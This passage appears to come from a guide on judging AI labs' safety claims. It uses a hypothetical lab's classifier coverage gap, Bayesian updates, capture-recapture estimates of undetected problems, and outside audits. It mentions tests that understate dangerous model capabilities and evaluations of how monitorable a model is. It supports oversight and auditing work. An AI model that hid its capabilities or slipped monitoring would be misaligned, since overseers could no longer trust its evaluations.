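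A single document can also mix topics that outsiders tested with topics they may not have tested. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for outside evaluations of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, but none under jailbreaks, health or hallucinations. Readers shouldn't assume that AISI's findings on alignment also support OpenAI's results on jailbreaks. It can be hard to check how far outside evaluations support a lab's results. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' conflicts of interest and level of access.

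If the evaluator and Tarn disagree, the reader's response should depend on the gap:

- If Tarn missed a problem (a detection gap), the reader should lower their trust in Tarn's other searches too.
- If the two rate a known problem differently (a severity gap), the reader has the facts and can apply their own standard.
- If the evaluator accepts "adequate" but not the evidence for it (a support gap), the reader should give Tarn's conclusion little weight, without assuming that the safeguards failed.

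An evaluator's agreement with a lab is more convincing when the evaluator has separate evidence. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. A million of Tarn's log entries would not make up for logging software that skipped contractors. Auditors who use a company's data must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. They also can't project results from hand-picked items to everything else. Similarly, an evaluator who tests only the most dangerous topics shouldn't assume the results hold for other topics.

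Brundage and colleagues place audits on a four-level scale. A level 1 audit can't detect when a company's practice differs from its documents. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and can catch cherry-picked results, but they still have to assume that the areas they didn't sample resemble the ones they did.

### Adjusting with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates the probability of a claim by comparing how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true with how often it would appear if the claim were false. The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI labs.

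Before opening the report, a reader puts the chance of a serious control failure at Tarn at 15%. The reader also assumes that labs report "adequate" in 70% of cases with a serious failure and in 97% of sound cases. The chance of a failure, given that Tarn reports "adequate", is then:

0.15 × 0.70 / (0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.97) = 11.3%

Tarn's report has lowered the chance by less than four percentage points. An outside opinion can change it much more. The table applies assumed rates to 10,000 imaginary labs. In it, an independent outsider misses 30% of failures, whether or not the lab missed them. An outsider who relies on the lab's evidence misses 80% of the failures that the lab missed. Both pass 97% of sound cases.

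| | Labs with a serious failure | Sound labs | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1,500 | 8,500 | 15% |
| Lab reports "adequate" | 1,050 | 8,245 | 11.3% |
| Independent outsider then agrees | 315 | 7,998 | 3.8% |
| Independent outsider then disagrees | 735 | 247 | 75% |
| Outsider relying on the lab's evidence then agrees | 840 | 7,998 | 9.5% |

When an outsider agrees with a lab, the chance that the lab's claim is wrong falls by two-thirds if the outsider worked independently, but hardly changes if it relied on the lab's evidence. Tarn's evaluator ran its own tests on the public service but never saw the contractors' platforms. A reasonable estimate for the claim that the classifiers screened every conversation is therefore closer to 9.5% than to 3.8%.

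The 70% is close to the 68% of restating companies in Rice and Weber's sample that had disclosed no related weakness. Labs could do better or worse than those companies. The 75% depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the outsider wrongly rejected 10% of sound cases instead of 3%, a disagreement would raise the chance of a failure only to 47%, though agreement would still lower it to about 4%.

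Readers who prefer other inputs can convert the starting chance to odds (15% is 15 to 85, or 0.176), then multiply by the ratio of the evidence's rate in failures to its rate in sound cases. That ratio is 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, for Tarn's report, 0.31 for independent agreement, and 0.82 for agreement based on the lab's evidence.

The starting chance matters a great deal. Public companies give a rough idea of the possible range, since about 4% of the largest and 37% of the smallest reported ineffective controls for fiscal 2025. With the other inputs unchanged, the results are:

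| Starting chance of a failure | Lab reports "adequate" | Independent outsider agrees | Outsider relying on the lab's evidence agrees | Independent outsider disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 47% |
| 15% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 23.6% | 8.7% | 20.3% | 88% |
| 50% | 41.9% | 18.2% | 37.3% | 94% |

Someone who starts at a 50% chance of failure and hears reassurance from both the lab and an independent outsider ends at 18%, still more worried than someone who starts at 15% and hears nothing. Two careful readers can therefore disagree about Tarn after reading the same documents. The probability alone also doesn't settle what to do, because a 3.8% chance of failure may be tolerable for a spam filter but not for a bioweapons filter.

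A lab could replace some of the guesses with measurements. In the 1970s, programmers planted known bugs in software to see how many the testers would find. Tarn could switch off the classifiers on 20 test accounts without telling the evaluator which ones. If the evaluator found 14, its estimated miss rate for that kind of fault would be about 30%, though with so few accounts the true rate could be quite different.

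### Estimating the problems nobody found

The detection record so far doesn't include the number of problems that managers and auditors both missed. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see. They catch some, mark them, release them and then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

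Suppose Tarn and an outsider search the same safeguards separately. Tarn finds 20 problems, the outsider finds 12, and six are on both lists.

| | Outsider found | Outsider missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn found | 6 | 14 |
| Tarn missed | 6 | 14 (estimated) |

The outsider found six of Tarn's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the problems, its 12 are 30% of 40. The simplest formula in El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, gives the same answer:

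20 × 12 / 6 = 40

Together the two searches found 26 different problems, so about 14 remain undiscovered. When the overlap is small, a slight change in it changes the estimate a lot. The estimated total would be 48 with five shared problems and 34 with seven. A version by the statistician Chapman, which corrects for small samples, gives 38 here.

El Emam and Laitenberger tested six such methods in simulated inspections of software with 30 defects and found Chapman's the best for two inspectors. They wanted to know whether the estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting again, which doesn't require an exact estimate. Tarn and the outsider have found about 65% of the estimated problems. That is above the 57% average that El Emam and Laitenberger cite for software inspections, but a lab that wanted to find at least 70% should search again.

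The formula assumes that every problem is equally easy to find and that one search doesn't influence the other. If both sides tend to miss the same problems, these assumptions fail and the estimate is too low. Suppose another 20 problems sit on a platform whose logs neither side can see. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 40, although 60 problems exist and 34 remain unfound. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies a related method to prompts for AI models, treats its estimate as a minimum that covers only what its search method could find.

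An outsider who starts from the lab's list can similarly make the estimate too low. If ten of the outsider's 12 problems came from Tarn's list, the formula would give a total of 24, with only two unfound. The result looks better because the outsider did less independent work. But if the outsider deliberately searches where Tarn did not, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. The two sides should therefore search the same systems and write down their lists before comparing them.

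Even a good estimate counts problems without weighing them. Fourteen unfound typing errors in a blocklist matter less than one unscreened platform.

### What to request next

A reader should first request whatever could change the estimate most. For Tarn that is evidence about the contractors' platforms, since the evaluator never saw them. Brundage and colleagues list many kinds of internal evidence that auditors could use, and several would help here:

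- incident reports, which might show earlier lapses in screening
- samples of raw logs, to compare with Tarn's summary
- release checklists and records of decisions, to see whether staff followed the policy
- a version of the model without safeguards, to learn how much harm it could do if the classifiers failed
- a check that the model the evaluator tested is the one Tarn's customers use

Most readers can't demand any of this, but a large customer, insurer or regulator may be able to. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and a deeper one at least $1 million. A reader with less influence could ask Tarn in writing which traffic the classifiers don't screen. A vague reply would be a reason to keep the estimate high.

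### Ratings stricter than the evidence required

One objection is that labs don't always choose the more comfortable answer, so it would be wrong to discount all their self-assessments equally. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards against weapons misuse and theft of the model, before it had determined that the model needed them. Anthropic said the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the standard.

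OpenAI did much the same in July. The *ChatGPT agent system card* treats the new product as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk, although OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), the extra safeguards included sending potentially unsafe requests to experts for review. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating.

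These cases are evidence against treating every rating as too mild, and they make a lab's reassuring ratings more believable. Suppose a cautious lab warns of a problem in 90% of cases with a serious failure, but also in 20% of sound cases. With the same starting chance of 15%, a report of "adequate" from this lab would leave a 2.2% chance of failure instead of 11.3%. Its warnings would be less informative, since many would be false.

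But a lab can rate a danger severely without showing that its safeguards against that danger work. Anthropic's classifiers were part of the ASL-3 safeguards it announced in May 2025, and the gap in screening contractors' chats began that same month. Anthropic was cautious about the model but wrong about how much of its traffic the safeguards covered, so a reader who trusted both claims equally would have been misled about the coverage.

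A precautionary rating may also result partly from a lab's own rules. Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold, so uncertainty alone could trigger them. A lab can also be cautious in one decision while loosening its other commitments, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of doing at the time of the Opus 4 release.

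A severe risk rating can even help sell a model, because a model that is dangerous at hacking is also skilled at it. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, paused some work and slowed the model down. OpenAI released the model less than a month later. The announcement called it the world's most intelligent and aligned model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and it was also OpenAI's first with a Critical cyber rating. Because that rating may attract customers, the costly delay is better evidence of caution.

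### Scores that flatter the model

Labs have a reason to overstate their models' performance on ordinary capability benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and judged it about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek had presented it as much closer, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

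DeepSeek may have reported its scores accurately. CAISI reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. But a lab can report accurate scores and still give a flattering picture through its choice of tests. CAISI's choice of tests also affects the ranking, and CAISI has its own interests as an agency of a government that competes with China over AI.

The wording of a prompt can also raise a score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Most developers had reported scores above their models' median score across a range of plausible prompts. They may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development, without intending to mislead. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* makes a similar point about older language models,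 whose performance even their developers found hard to measure.

A lab's comparisons with rivals need extra care. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on openly released models and found that 22 copied at least some rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed. Only eight reran the rival models under one set-up, and only eight included any test by a third party.

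Labs have an incentive to score low when a high score would mean danger. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman argues that labs underestimate their models' dangerous abilities because their tests don't draw those abilities out fully. A lab might, for example, give a model fewer attempts and worse tools when testing its hacking than when testing its programming. Readers can compare the two set-ups if the lab describes them.

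### Larger and smaller discounts

A lab's self-assessment deserves less trust when the lab benefits from the result, chose the criteria and holds the only evidence. It deserves more trust when making the claim harms the lab or when others can easily check the claim.

| Claim | Likely error | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| "Our safeguards cover all use of the model" | The lab has overlooked a platform or group of users | Larger |
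| "The model is just below our danger threshold" | The lab drew the line and judged the close call | Larger |
| "The model can't do this dangerous task" | Weak tests understate its ability | Larger |
| "Our model beats its rivals" | Favourable tests or prompts overstate its ability | Larger, unless an outsider reran the comparison |
| "We can't rule out this danger" | The lab may overstate the danger | Smaller |
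| "This safeguard failed" | The lab may understate the harm or miss related failures | Smaller for the failure itself |
| A score published with its prompts and settings | Others can repeat the test and expose a mistake | Smaller |

Readers should trust a lab more when it admits a problem, but only about that problem. If Tarn reports that its classifiers missed one contractor platform, readers should readily believe it. They should be slower to believe that the other platforms are fine, because Tarn has shown that it can overlook one.
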